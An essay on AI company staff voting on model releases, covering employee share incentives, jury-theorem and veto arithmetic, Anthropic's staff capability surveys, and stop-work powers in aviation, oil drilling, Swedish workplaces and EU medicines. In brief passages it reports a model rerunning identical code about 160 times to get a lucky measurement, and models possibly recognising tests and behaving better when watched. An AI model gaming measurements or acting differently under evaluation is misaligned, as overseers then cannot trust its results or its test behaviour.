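OpenAI's staff have been able to sell more of their shares while the company was still private. *还没IPO，OpenAI 600名员工已套现66亿美元* (2026), from the Chinese business site 36氪, reports that about 600 of them sold $6.6 billion in shares in October 2025. About 75 people reached the limit of $30 million each, and the others averaged about $8.3 million. Only staff who had held their shares for two years could take part. *传OpenAI回购70亿美元员工持股为潜在IPO做准备 估值维持8520亿美元*, published by 金融界 in August 2026, reports that the company then bought back about $7 billion more from current and former staff. OpenAI's valuation rose from $500 billion to $852 billion between the two sales.

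According to Wilson (2026), in *AI liquidity*, OpenAI and Anthropic staff had cashed out $14 billion by June 2026. Some staff could have sold but chose not to. In a sale earlier that year, Anthropic's staff offered fewer shares than investors wanted to buy, and 金融界 suggests that some were waiting for a better price after the company went public.

Selling shares has two opposite effects on how someone votes later. A person who has made $8 million from sales would not be ruined if the company collapsed, so they can more easily accept a gamble on their remaining shares. They also gain less from the next release, so any moral concern has more influence on their vote. Which effect is stronger probably varies from person to person. The sales do at least create a group of people who understand the technology and no longer need the money.

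Recent hires may be in the opposite position. Suppose an employee has options to buy shares at $90 when the market price is $100, so that each option would bring $10 if exercised today. A 5 percent rise in the share price would add $5, half the option's present value, while a disaster would cost the employee only the $10. Because the gain is not small relative to the loss, the full formula applies, giving a threshold of 33 percent. A new engineer with valuable options could accept far more risk than a founder who owns shares outright.

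Google DeepMind employees who receive shares in its parent company, Alphabet, also have a stake in web search and advertising. One model release is likely to affect their wealth less than it would at a company that sells little besides AI. A disaster would probably cost them less too, so it is unclear whether their threshold for approving a release would be higher or lower.

### Shares promised to charity

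Staff who plan to give their shares away may still want a higher share price, because it would make their donations worth more. About half of Anthropic's employees take part in its donation scheme, according to Canelakes. The company adds three shares for every one pledged by longer-serving employees and one for every one pledged by newer employees. TechCrunch estimated that staff had pledged about $23 billion, which would bring in about $53 billion more from the company at a share price of $95.

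These donations could make staff either more or less cautious. Suppose the employee with $2 million in shares and $10 million of moral concern pledges half of the shares and receives the three-to-one match. If the employee stops caring about the pledged half, the threshold falls from 0.8 to about 0.5 percent. But the charity would receive $4 million in shares, and a 5 percent rise would give it another $200,000. If the employee values the charity's money as much as their own, the threshold rises to 1.7 percent. People who give away half of their shares probably care a good deal about what the gift can do, so the second result may well be more realistic.

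Anthropic's co-founders have promised to give away 80 percent of their shares, though the company's stock market filing describes these pledges as voluntary and revocable. Their combined holdings were worth about $99 billion at the last private price (Sataua, 2026, *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*) and about $139 billion when the company went public. Even if they keep their pledges, a successful release would leave them with more to spend on themselves and more to give away.

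### Who should vote

A company that wants a staff vote to make releases safer should favour voters who gain little from a release, or reduce what voters gain, rather than simply give a vote to everyone who owns shares. Counting votes by person rather than by share, as Mondragon does, would help. The founders and the richest early hires would then have one vote each, like everyone else, so employees with smaller holdings would usually decide the result.

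Anthropic already separates votes from money in one sense. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) creates Class E stock for employees other than the co-founders. The stock lets them vote on "certain limited matters" but carries no share of the company's profits. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) had reported plans for employees to cast tie-breaking votes on some corporate issues. On Mowshowitz's reading in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the founders and employees together can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Class E voting rights are not known to cover model releases.

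The founders have a similar arrangement. Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the founders' joint company owns one share with 50.1 percent of the vote on most matters that go to shareholders and no right to profits. But each founder also owns about 240 million ordinary shares, and many employees own ordinary shares too. Voters who own ordinary shares still have a financial interest in the outcome, even if the voting share carries no right to profits. The Trust goes further in separating votes from money, because Anthropic intends its trustees to be "financially disinterested".

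A company could apply that standard to a small group of employees by paying them a fixed salary and exchanging their shares for a fund that invests in many industries. They would also need secure jobs, since employees without shares can still fear dismissal or hope for promotion. This would be expensive, because the people most worth having as voters would give up a great deal. According to 36氪, Meta and others have offered AI researchers pay packages worth over $100 million.

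A cheaper option would be to let voters keep their shares but forbid them to sell for, say, five years after a release they voted on. They could not then take the gain and leave before the harm appeared, which would bring the 12.5 percent threshold in the second table back towards 5 percent. To get the threshold much below 5 percent, the company would still have to choose voters for their moral concern, which is hard to measure and easy to fake. It could look for people who had turned down money on principle, but one decision may have several motives. For example, most of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave in November 2023 unless Sam Altman returned as chief executive, but a large sale of their shares was also at stake.

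Contractors who test models usually own no shares and would gain less from a higher share price, though they may depend on the company for their next contract. Former employees who have sold all their shares would have even less financial stake in the release. But people further from the company's payroll also tend to know less about the model, and a voter with the right threshold can still choose wrongly if their estimate of *q* is poor.

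## What staff know, and how a voting rule turns it into a decision

People who work with an AI model every day notice faults that executives may never hear about. But most employees know only one part of the model well, and learn about the rest from the same evaluation report the executives read. The value of a staff vote therefore depends on whether employees make different mistakes and on how many objections it takes to stop a release. Giving voters separate evidence usually improves the decision more than adding voters does.

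### What people close to a model notice

When AI companies release a major model, they publish a system card, a long document that describes the model's tests and their results. In the card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, Anthropic reported that its automated tests of AI research skill no longer distinguished recent models because the tests had become too easy. The company relied mainly on what staff saw when they used the model in their own work. One employee asked for a technical tutorial, found four factual errors, and kept finding errors after twice asking the model to check its facts. Another asked the model to speed up some code. The model finished the job and then ran about 160 more experiments, mostly repeats of identical code to get a lucky measurement.

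The test scores would not have revealed these habits, so this is good evidence that working closely with a model matters. It is weaker evidence for a vote, because the staff's knowledge reached the decision without one. The Responsible Scaling Officer talked to employees, watched their work, and judged that the model was not close to replacing them. Better knowledge can also favour a release as easily as a hold. Here, what staff had noticed made the model look less dangerous, because a model that invents facts is less able to do research on its own.

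Staff can also be too impressed by a new model. In the first weeks of internal use, some claimed that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions independently. When Anthropic checked each claim, it found that the contribution was real, but smaller than it first appeared or different in kind. In some cases the model had reliably carried out a plan a person had given it. Anthropic checked mainly the enthusiastic claims, so it did not learn how often staff had underrated the model.

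On most dangers, even technical staff would depend on somebody else's summary. A virologist who tests a model, for example, may know nothing about its ability to carry out cyberattacks. A vote could still be useful, either by averaging out many people's mistakes in reading the summary or by letting the few who have seen a fault speak up. These two benefits call for different voting rules.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

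The French mathematician and philosopher Condorcet published the classic argument for averaging out mistakes in 1785. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) states it, the theorem concerns a choice between two options, one of which is correct. Suppose that *n* people vote, that *n* is odd, and that each person has the same probability *c* of choosing correctly. If *c* is above one half and the voters' errors are independent, the probability that the majority is right rises with *n* and approaches certainty. That probability is

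the sum of C(*n*, *k*) × *c*^*k* × (1 − *c*)^(*n* − *k*) over every *k* greater than *n*/2,

where *k* is the number of voters who are right and C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* people from *n*.

| Chance that each voter is right | Majority of 11 is right | Majority of 101 is right |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 92% | over 99.9% |
| 55% | 63% | 84% |
| 40% | 25% | 2% |

Eleven fairly good judges are therefore much better than one. But the theorem also implies that if voters are wrong more often than right, adding more of them makes the group more likely to be wrong.

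The theorem also assumes that there is a correct answer. If employees disagree only because their release thresholds differ, the majority just shows which preference is more common. The theorem fits factual questions better, such as whether outsiders can get past the model's safeguards. A company could put such questions to its staff and decide in advance which answers would put the release on hold.

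### When everyone reads the same report

Independence means that, whether the model is actually safe or unsafe, one voter's mistake does not change the probability that another voter is mistaken. A secret ballot stops people from copying each other's votes, but it does not guarantee independence, because the same misleading evidence can still fool them all, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out.

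Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, give a courtroom example. An observer who knows that the defendant is guilty learns that the first ten jurors have voted to acquit. The observer would expect the eleventh to acquit too, because the evidence all the jurors saw must be misleading.

Suppose eleven employees vote after reading one evaluation report. In 80 percent of cases the report is sound, and each voter has an 80 percent chance of being right. In the other 20 percent it is misleading, and each has only a 30 percent chance. The average voter is still right 70 percent of the time, as before. The majority is right about 99 percent of the time when the report is sound but only 8 percent when it is misleading, which gives about 81 percent overall. If each voter instead had an independent 70 percent chance of being right, the majority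 would be right about 92 percent of the time.

More voters would not help, because voting can correct people's mistakes in reading the report but not errors in the report itself. With 1,001 voters, the majority would be right 80 percent of the time, which is exactly how often the report is sound. Dietrich and List prove more generally that as a jury grows, its reliability approaches the probability that the evidence is not misleading.

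One expert who read every report perfectly would also be right 80 percent of the time. If a company's main problem is a chief executive who misreads good reports, a few skilled specialists could fix that about as well as a vote of the whole staff, and Caputo's proposal to protect such specialists looks easier to carry out.

A second and third report would improve the vote's accuracy much more. Suppose 33 employees split into three groups of eleven, and each group votes on a separate report with errors independent of the others'. Each group is right 81 percent of the time, and at least two of the three are right about 90 percent of the time. If all 33 read the same report, the majority is right only about 80 percent of the time. The workers' council at Mayc in effect commissioned a second report when it hired its own engineers.

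Separate reports can still be wrong for the same reason. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations the possibility that models have stronger hidden capabilities, and recognise tests more often, than the company believes. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use, which could mislead every team that tests it in a similar way.

Outside testers are also only partly independent. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, judged Claude Mythos 5.2 substantially better than an earlier model on tasks with checkable answers. It based this mainly on the model's performance on one task and on Anthropic's answers in a questionnaire and an interview with a researcher.

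Voters who follow a leader cause a similar problem. Suppose the head of research and ten colleagues are each right 70 percent of the time when they think for themselves, but each colleague copies the head's vote half the time. The majority is then right about 73 percent of the time, barely better than the head's 70 percent. A secret ballot would help most if people voted before they heard the head's opinion.

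### How many objections should stop a release

A majority vote works badly when only a few people can see the danger. Suppose twenty reviewers examine each model, and each wrongly objects to 5 percent of safe models and rightly objects to 30 percent of unsafe ones. If a single objection is enough to hold a model, a safe model gets through only when none of the twenty objects. The chance of that is 0.95 to the twentieth power, or about 36 percent, so the company needlessly holds about 64 percent of safe models.

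| Objections needed to hold a model | Safe models held | Unsafe models caught |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64% | over 99% |
| 2 | 26% | 99% |
| 3 | 8% | 96% |
| 5 | 0.3% | 76% |
| 11 (a majority) | almost none | 2% |

A majority rule would let through 98 percent of the unsafe models, because on average only six of the twenty reviewers object to an unsafe model. A vote of all staff could fail in the same way if the few people who knew about a fault could not persuade the rest, as happened to the engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. In this example, letting any three objections block a release works far better, because it catches nearly all the unsafe models and still protects the company from one or two mistaken reviewers.

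Letting one person block a release would hold up far more safe models. If 10 of every 100 models are unsafe, moving from three objections to one adds about 147 needless holds for each extra unsafe model caught. That tradeoff could be justified only for the most dangerous models, and a company that held nearly two-thirds of its safe models would probably get rid of the rule. Safe models would be delayed much less if one objection led only to a few days of further testing and a longer hold required several objections.

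These figures also hold only if the reviewers' errors are independent. Suppose the reviewers all rely on one report, which misses the danger in one unsafe model out of five. Each reviewer objects to an unsafe model that the report misses 2 percent of the time, and to other unsafe models 37 percent of the time. The report also makes one safe model in ten look dangerous. Each reviewer objects to those models 32 percent of the time, and to other safe models 2 percent of the time. On average, each reviewer is as accurate as before.

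| Rule | Safe models held, independent errors | Safe models held, shared report | Unsafe models caught, independent errors | Unsafe models caught, shared report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 objection | 64% | 40% | over 99% | 87% |
| 3 objections | 8% | 10% | 96% | 80% |

The shared report makes the single veto less disruptive, because false alarms now tend to involve the same few models. But both rules miss many more unsafe models. When the report misses the danger, the three-objection rule catches fewer than 1 in 100 of those models and the single veto catches a third, mostly by luck. If all twenty reviewers always agreed, any of these rules would catch only 30 percent of unsafe models, the same as one reviewer.

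### The unilateralist's curse

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a group of scientists who accidentally create an airborne form of HIV. Most of them think publishing the discovery is too risky, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference. When each member of a group can act alone, the most optimistic member decides for everyone, even if all of them want only what is best for the world.

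In a model by Bostrom and colleagues, each person's estimate of an action's value is the true value plus a random error. Suppose the action is harmful, with a true value of −1, and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. One person has about a 16 percent chance of wrongly thinking the action worthwhile. If four people can each act alone, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 50 percent, and with five it is 58 percent. Bostrom's group calls this the unilateralist's curse.

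When anyone can veto an action, the most pessimistic person decides, which Bostrom and colleagues treat as the unilateralist's curse in reverse. If the action's true value is +1 and any one of five people can block it, there is a 58 percent chance that someone blocks it by mistake. The permanent members of the United Nations Security Council hold this kind of power.

AI companies face the original curse as a group. If five companies could each release an equally harmful AI model, the most optimistic would tend to go first. In the same mathematical model, requiring a second, independent approval at every company would cut the chance of a release from 58 percent to 12 percent. If just one company required it, the chance would fall only to 51 percent. A veto at one company may therefore improve that company's decisions without making the world much safer from harmful models that its rivals can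 also release.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest a majority vote as one remedy, because the result depends on the middle estimate rather than the extremes. People who can act alone can also correct for the curse themselves, as *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* discusses. A reviewer about to cast the only objection should consider why nineteen colleagues who saw the same evidence did not object. If the reviewer has seen something the others have not, such as a safeguard failing, it makes sense to show them before the vote.

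Majorities are sometimes wrong about the lone dissenter. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that people bring up the curse mainly to stop someone else from acting. Bostrom and colleagues themselves discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War even though most of his colleagues with the same access would presumably have voted against the leak. An employee who loses a release vote should therefore be free to take a warning to the board or a regulator.

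### How Anthropic has polled its staff

Anthropic has surveyed some of its employees on whether a model has reached a dangerous level of capability. These surveys are the nearest thing to a record of how staff might judge a release, though they were not votes on one.

One danger the company watches for is a model that can automate AI research, which could make progress too fast to control. In early 2026 the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to conclude that Claude Opus 4.6 could not do this. The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 percent, so the answers could not distinguish an employee who thought the chance was 1 percent from one who thought it was 45 percent.

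Five of the 16 at first chose a higher answer. Anthropic asked those five, but not the other 11, what they had meant. Anthropic said they had been thinking of a different or easier standard, or had become more doubtful about the model on reflection. Afterwards, 15 of the 16 put the chance below 50 percent, and the other never answered the question directly.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) criticises this procedure. Employees might feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than in a survey, although METR saw no sign of strong pressure in the summaries it received. The survey's wording also hinted at the expected answer by asking about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but based this on its own tests and on months of public use without credible reports of trouble.

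If three objections had been enough to stop the model, the first answers would have stopped it and the revised ones would have let it through. The five may have misunderstood the question, but someone who can question only the dissenters and then count again has great influence over the result, much like the Yugoslav council chair who put forward the draft. A staff vote would need a rule that the first count stands, or that any follow-up questions go to people on both sides.

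Anthropic surveyed 18 employees about Mythos Preview. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four gave it a 50 percent chance of doing so after three more months of work on the tools around it. Anthropic suspected that discussing the question with them would lower these numbers, but this time it did not hold those discussions. The company decided, with less confidence than for any earlier model, that Mythos Preview had not crossed the threshold.

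Technical staff also estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as working without AI. Anthropic accepted that they felt this speed-up but calculated that the overall pace of research progress had less than doubled, partly because testing new ideas also takes computing power. METR, which has run randomised trials of AI's effect on programmers, doubts that people judge such effects accurately. Staff may know exactly where a model fails and still misjudge its effect on the whole field.

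The question became harder later in the year. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported that the model was far from replacing the company's researchers and that AI had not caused a sustained doubling in the pace of development. METR then finished an 11-week study inside the company, using internal data, employee surveys and about 15 interviews. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimated models were improving at roughly twice the previous pace on well-defined tasks (range 1.1 to 2.9 times) and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI.

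METR's *Review of the “Risks from automated R&D” section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) describes decisions about whether a model has crossed such a line as "a function of vibes". He thinks they usually turn out well, but disputes Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the line.

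People with unusually good access therefore reached different conclusions from much the same evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) acknowledges that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine that evidence. In such a case, a yes-or-no ballot would lose useful information. Asking each voter for a probability would be better, and METR recommends this for the surveys, along with neutral wording and more respondents. An average of 5 percent can hide a few people who think the risk is 40 percent, and the company should hear from them before it releases the model.

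### People who chose to build AI

AI company staff are not a random sample of people who understand AI. In August 2026 Anthropic asked 1,334 of its employees and 10,980 American adults mostly the same questions, according to a Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026). *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that the two groups had similar views of what AI could already do but very different expectations for its future.

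| Belief or experience | Anthropic staff | American public |
|---|---|---|
| AI will be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 91% | 39% |
| AI will be able to do at least 80% of my current work by 2030 | over half | 5% (workers) |
| A task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI | 59% | 26% (those who use AI at work) |

The staff may well be right, because they see models before the public does and know how fast the last few improved. But nobody can check the forecasts until 2030, and the questions in the table are about progress and work, not how much danger people would accept. High expectations could make staff more eager to release models or more afraid of them.

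Agreement this wide suggests that 1,334 employees count as far fewer than 1,334 independent judges. Part of the agreement probably comes from better information, but some must come from working in one company, reading the same internal messages and learning to think about AI in the same terms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists shared concepts and methods, as well as shared evidence, among the things that lead voters to make the same mistakes.

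Hiring adds to the problem, because people who think nobody should build such powerful models mostly do not apply to build them, and employees who come to that view have reason to leave. Suppose half of all qualified engineers think a planned model is too dangerous to make, and the other half are willing to work on it. A staff vote to release it would then be unanimous, even though the profession was evenly divided. Bostrom and colleagues note a similar bias in any vote limited to those able to carry out a project, since people who thought it a bad idea may never have acquired the means.

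Selection can also make staff more cautious than the public. Some people join an AI company because they fear the technology and want careful people to build it, and they may want to delay a release at a lower probability of serious harm than an average engineer would. The expectations survey cannot show which effect is stronger. A company could find out by asking new employees, before they own many shares, what probability of serious harm would make them delay a release, and asking the same question of qualified people who turned down its job offers.

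Giving outside reviewers votes would include people who had not chosen to work at the company. They would need nearly the same access as staff. METR's study suggests this is possible, although METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Outsiders with a vote could consider such evidence without publishing it.

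## When employees hold the power to stop work or block a product

In several industries, an engineer, an inspector or an ordinary worker can stop dangerous work or refuse to approve a product. These powers are the closest existing parallel to giving AI staff a formal say over releases, and their record is mixed. Swedish safety representatives use theirs every year. On the Deepwater Horizon oil rig, nobody stopped the job in time, and Boeing employees who certify aircraft have faced pressure from colleagues to give their approval.

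One person can usually use these powers alone, so they differ from a vote. Cases involving them show whether employees dare to object and whether their objections stand, but not what a majority would decide. The best-documented cases are disasters, since a stop that prevents an accident seldom leads to an official inquiry. The record therefore probably makes these powers look weaker than they are.

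### Challenger: engineers who could only advise

On January 28, 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people aboard. Cold had stiffened the rubber O-rings that should have sealed a joint in a booster rocket, and hot gas escaped through the joint. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, had warned NASA about the cold the night before.

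In a teleconference that evening, Thiokol advised in writing against launching below 53 degrees Fahrenheit, the seal temperature on the coldest earlier flight. The overnight forecast was well below freezing. NASA's managers attacked the advice, and Thiokol asked for a few minutes to talk privately. Two of its engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, argued again for a delay. A senior executive then told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers agreed to recommend the launch, and the engineers had no vote.

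The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that the officials who made the final decision did not know about the original written advice against launching, or that the engineers still opposed the launch after their managers gave way. It thought the officials would have been highly unlikely to launch if they had known all the facts. On that view, a rule that every engineer's objection must reach those officials would probably have been enough to prevent the launch. The Commission also noted that nobody had invited a safety representative to the teleconference.

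A veto for Thiokol's engineers would almost certainly have stopped the Challenger launch. One NASA manager said he was appalled by the company's advice not to launch but would not go against it. The crew would have survived that day, but the faulty joint would still have endangered later flights. The engineers had gone along with earlier launches even though O-rings had come back with heat damage. According to the Presidential Commission, NASA had years earlier rejected its own engineers' judgement that the design was unacceptable. A veto then might have removed the danger altogether. A staff vote on a model's release would come late in development, as a veto on the launch would have.

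A wider vote might not have stopped the launch. Most people on the teleconference were not O-ring specialists, and a sensible voter who saw only the engineers' charts could have sided with NASA's managers. The charts left out the flights without damage, so the managers could point to a warm flight with damage and doubt that temperature mattered. The pattern is much clearer across all earlier flights, with damage on 3 of the 20 flights at 66 degrees or above and on all four of the colder ones.

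A formal vote would also have required a plain yes or no from Rockwell, which built the shuttle itself, making it harder for the company to leave the officials in charge in doubt. Rockwell was worried about ice on the launch pad, but the officials did not clearly understand that it considered the launch unsafe.

The Commission blamed poor communication and management, and that account has dominated discussion ever since, according to *Power to Explore*, a history of the NASA centre that managed the boosters. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argues instead that engineers and managers had together come to treat O-ring damage as normal over successive flights, and that the managers followed their usual rules that night. If she is right, giving engineers more power earlier might have changed less than the final dispute suggests, because for years they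 had agreed with managers that the risk was acceptable.

The Thiokol staff who opposed the Challenger launch suffered for speaking up. Thiokol moved Allan McDonald, a manager, to a lesser job after he testified about the teleconference. Members of Congress protested, and the company then put him in charge of redesigning the joint. Boisjoly was shut out of the work and left. Thiokol later promised that any engineer who disagreed with its final recommendation on the redesign could tell NASA directly.

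### Deepwater Horizon: a power that everyone had

The Deepwater Horizon rig was finishing an oil well in the Gulf of Mexico when the well blew out on April 20, 2010. The US Chemical Safety Board's *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016) reports that 11 people died and 17 were injured. The well then leaked oil for almost three months.

Everyone on the rig had the authority to stop a job they thought unsafe. BP, which was drilling the well, and Transocean, which owned the rig, both told workers so. This gave them more formal power than Thiokol's engineers had, because they didn't need a manager's agreement to use it.

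That evening the crew tested whether the cement at the bottom of the well was keeping oil and gas out. They lowered the pressure inside the well, and it rose again several times, which meant the cement was leaking. But a second pipe showed no pressure, and after some discussion the crew and BP's representatives accepted a mistaken explanation for the difference. They declared the test a success and went on replacing the heavy drilling mud with seawater. This removed the weight holding back the oil and gas, and the well blew out less than two hours later.

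gCaptain's *CSB Animation Details Deepwater Horizon Blowout* reproduces the conclusions of investigators, who listed the crew's failure to stop work among the faults. They also criticised bridge officers who received 20 alarms for the highest level of gas but did not tell the engine room to shut down the engines, the most likely source of the spark.

Stopping work would have been expensive. The rig was six weeks late leaving the well, and a rig like it, with its crew, could cost up to $1 million a day, according to Human Factors 101's *Macondo (Deepwater Horizon)*. A report described in Safety+Health's *Blame to go around* concluded that the companies made a series of decisions that saved time and money without fully appreciating the risks.

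In a survey that Transocean commissioned a few weeks before the blowout, 46 percent of the rig's respondents thought some colleagues feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations. But the same reviewers rated the rig fairly strong on safety management, so fear is unlikely to be the main explanation.

The crew's mistaken reading of the test was probably more important. They were standing on top of the well, and several of the men who carried on with the work died, so they had a very strong reason to avoid a disaster. But they greatly underestimated its probability, and having the authority to stop work did not correct that. Neither company had a standard procedure for interpreting the test, so nobody could point to a number that required the job to stop.

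In 2013 the US offshore regulator required companies to give all workers the authority to stop work when there is imminent danger, without reprisals. The rule covers serious harm to the environment as well as to people, which makes it one of the few employee stop powers that clearly protect outsiders. But the crew of the Deepwater Horizon already had most of this authority, and the new rule would not have helped them interpret the pressure reading.

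### Boeing: employees who sign for the regulator

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) delegates part of its authority to more than 1,000 Boeing employees, known as unit members, who check that the company's aircraft meet safety rules. They approve designs, witness tests and inspect aircraft. If a unit member refuses to sign, Boeing cannot lawfully treat the work as approved, although the FAA can overrule the refusal. Of the arrangements considered here, this is the most like giving AI company engineers a veto over their employer's product.

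Despite this power, 39 percent of the unit members who replied to an internal Boeing survey in 2016 said they perceived undue pressure, and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it, according to a 2020 report by the US House transportation committee. The committee was investigating the 737 MAX after two crashes, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killed 346 people.

Congress responded in 2020 with a law that bars supervisors at makers of large aircraft from interfering with unit members' work. Boeing separated the unit members' management from the design engineers and business units, and in 2022 appointed an ombudsperson to advise unit members. Congress also ordered an expert review. The review's report, FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*, came out in February 2024 and drew on more than 250 interviews and 4,000 pages of Boeing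 documents.

The panel found that the reorganisation had reduced the opportunities for retaliation but not removed them, particularly in decisions about pay and about who would be furloughed first. Some engineers among the unit members still reported in practice to their old supervisors, who controlled their pay and career path and took part in the yearly audit of how they used their authority. Some unit members who had raised concerns about interference said their managers then treated them differently or changed their assignments without being asked.

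Pressure also came from within the FAA. Its staff described cases in which FAA managers had reached agreements with Boeing that overruled both the unit member and the FAA's oversight team, without consulting either. In *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations* (2024), the FAA accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations, including one that FAA managers consult the oversight team before settling such disputes.

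The panel collected examples but did not count them, and no one has published figures on how often unit members refuse to sign. Most refusals may cause no trouble. When the panel asked Boeing for data on whether the new protections worked, the company provided none, so panel members concluded that it was not actively checking.

In September 2025 the FAA proposed fines of $3.1 million against Boeing for hundreds of violations between September 2023 and February 2024. In one of them, more than two years after the law and the reorganisation, a Boeing employee from outside the unit pressed a unit member to sign off a 737 MAX so that the company could meet its delivery schedule, although the member had found that the aircraft did not comply with the standards. The unit member did at least reach the right judgement, and the regulator eventually found out.

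Schedule pressure affected many employees besides the certifying staff. In a May 2024 Boeing survey, only 47 percent of respondents responded favourably to the statement that schedule pressure did not cause their team to lower its standards, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2024). The other 53 percent may include people with no opinion, so the figure doesn't show that most teams lowered their standards.

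### Sweden: stop first, then call an inspector

Swedish workplaces with at least five employees must have a safety representative. The local union usually appoints the representative, but the workers choose if there is no union. The Swedish Work Environment Authority's *Suspension of work by safety representatives* explains how the representative can stop a job that poses a serious and immediate threat to someone's life or health.

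The representative tells the employer that the work must stop and writes down the reason. If the employer agrees, they fix the problem, and work resumes once the representative is satisfied. Otherwise, the employer calls the Authority, which normally inspects the workplace that day or the next. It then either forbids the work or lets it resume. Both sides have three weeks to appeal to a court.

The Authority, whose Swedish name is Arbetsmiljöverket, publishes the number of stops that employers ask it to rule on.

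| Year | Stops referred to the Authority | Inspections |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 103 | 62 |
| 2022 | 103 | 47 |
| 2023 | 90 | 39 |
| 2024 | 76 | 31 |
| 2025 | 112 | 51 |

Sweden has about 96,000 safety representatives, according to union figures in Arbetsmiljöverket's *Återrapportering av regeringsuppdraget om att fler ska vilja engagera sig som skyddsombud* (2024). There is roughly one disputed stop a year for every 860 of them. The total number of stops is higher, because employers who accept a stop do not have to report it. Even so, letting representatives stop work on their own authority has not paralysed Swedish industry.

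The tables on stops in Arbetsmiljöverket's annual report for 2025 do not show how often inspectors agree with the representative, because they count cases and inspections but not rulings. In many cases the two sides find their own solution after the Authority gets them to talk, so it never has to rule. A low share of upheld stops would not prove that representatives stop work without good reason, because employers may settle the cases they expect to lose.

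Representatives can also take the slower route of asking the Authority to rule on a risk while work continues. They did so 469 times in 2025, about four times the number of disputed stops that reached the Authority. Most seem to stop work only in emergencies, as the law intends.

Swedish law protects safety representatives fairly well. Section 10 of the Swedish Work Environment Act says that nobody may hinder representatives in their duties, and the Act also frees them from paying for losses caused by a stop. A handbook from the graduates' union Akavia (2025) lists further protection for union representatives where the employer has a collective agreement.

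People still hesitate to take on the role. In focus groups for the Authority's 2024 report, manual workers' unions said candidates feared falling out with their boss and colleagues. Others had insecure jobs and thought that being seen as troublesome might keep them from getting another contract. In an older survey cited by OSHwiki, an encyclopedia run by the EU's workplace safety agency, only half of safety representatives felt their employer supported them, though just 5 percent felt it worked against them.

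The Swedish power is meant to protect people at work. The most common reasons for a stop in 2025 were threats or violence, and problems with the indoor environment. Nearly half of the disputed stops were in education or in health and social care. A teacher who stops work because of a violent pupil is protecting colleagues, but other pupils may miss lessons. The figures show that employees will use a stop power when they or their colleagues are in danger. They are much weaker evidence that AI staff would use one to protect strangers, which fits the evidence on pollution and recalls.

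### European medicines: nothing leaves without a signature

A company that makes or imports medicines in the European Union must have at least one Qualified Person, typically an experienced pharmacist, chemist or biologist. Under the EU's 2001 directive on human medicines, this person must certify every batch before it goes on sale. By signing, they confirm that the company made and tested the batch according to the law and the product's marketing authorisation, the licence that sets out what the medicine must contain and how the company must make it. A chief executive without the qualifications cannot lawfully sign instead.

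The Qualified Person records each certification in a register, which the company must keep available to inspectors for at least five years. A Qualified Person who certifies carelessly can face disciplinary proceedings, and countries may suspend them during those proceedings. Certifying a doubtful batch because a plant manager wants it shipped therefore puts the Qualified Person's own career at risk.

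Qualified Persons are still employees, and the directive does not forbid the company from dismissing them. But the company must tell the regulator immediately if it replaces one unexpectedly, so inspectors can ask why. EU whistleblower rules also protect employees who report breaches of medicine safety law, although reporting a breach is not the same as refusing to sign.

There appears to be no EU-wide count of the batches that Qualified Persons refuse, and one would be hard to interpret. Companies often throw away a batch that fails a laboratory test before anyone asks for a signature, so a small number of refusals could mean either that the power is unimportant or that it works very well. No inquiry like the one at Boeing has examined how much pressure Qualified Persons face. The design looks good on paper, but the case for it is weaker without a record of use.

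The limits of this power are better known. In July 2018 European regulators began recalling blood-pressure medicines containing valsartan, after finding a probable carcinogen in the active ingredient from a Chinese manufacturer. The contamination dated from a 2012 change in the manufacturing process. For about six years, contaminated batches reached patients with the required certification. The standard tests did not check for that substance, so even the most conscientious expert would have missed it. AI evaluations also test mainly for dangers that someone has already thought of.

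### When do people use a stop power?

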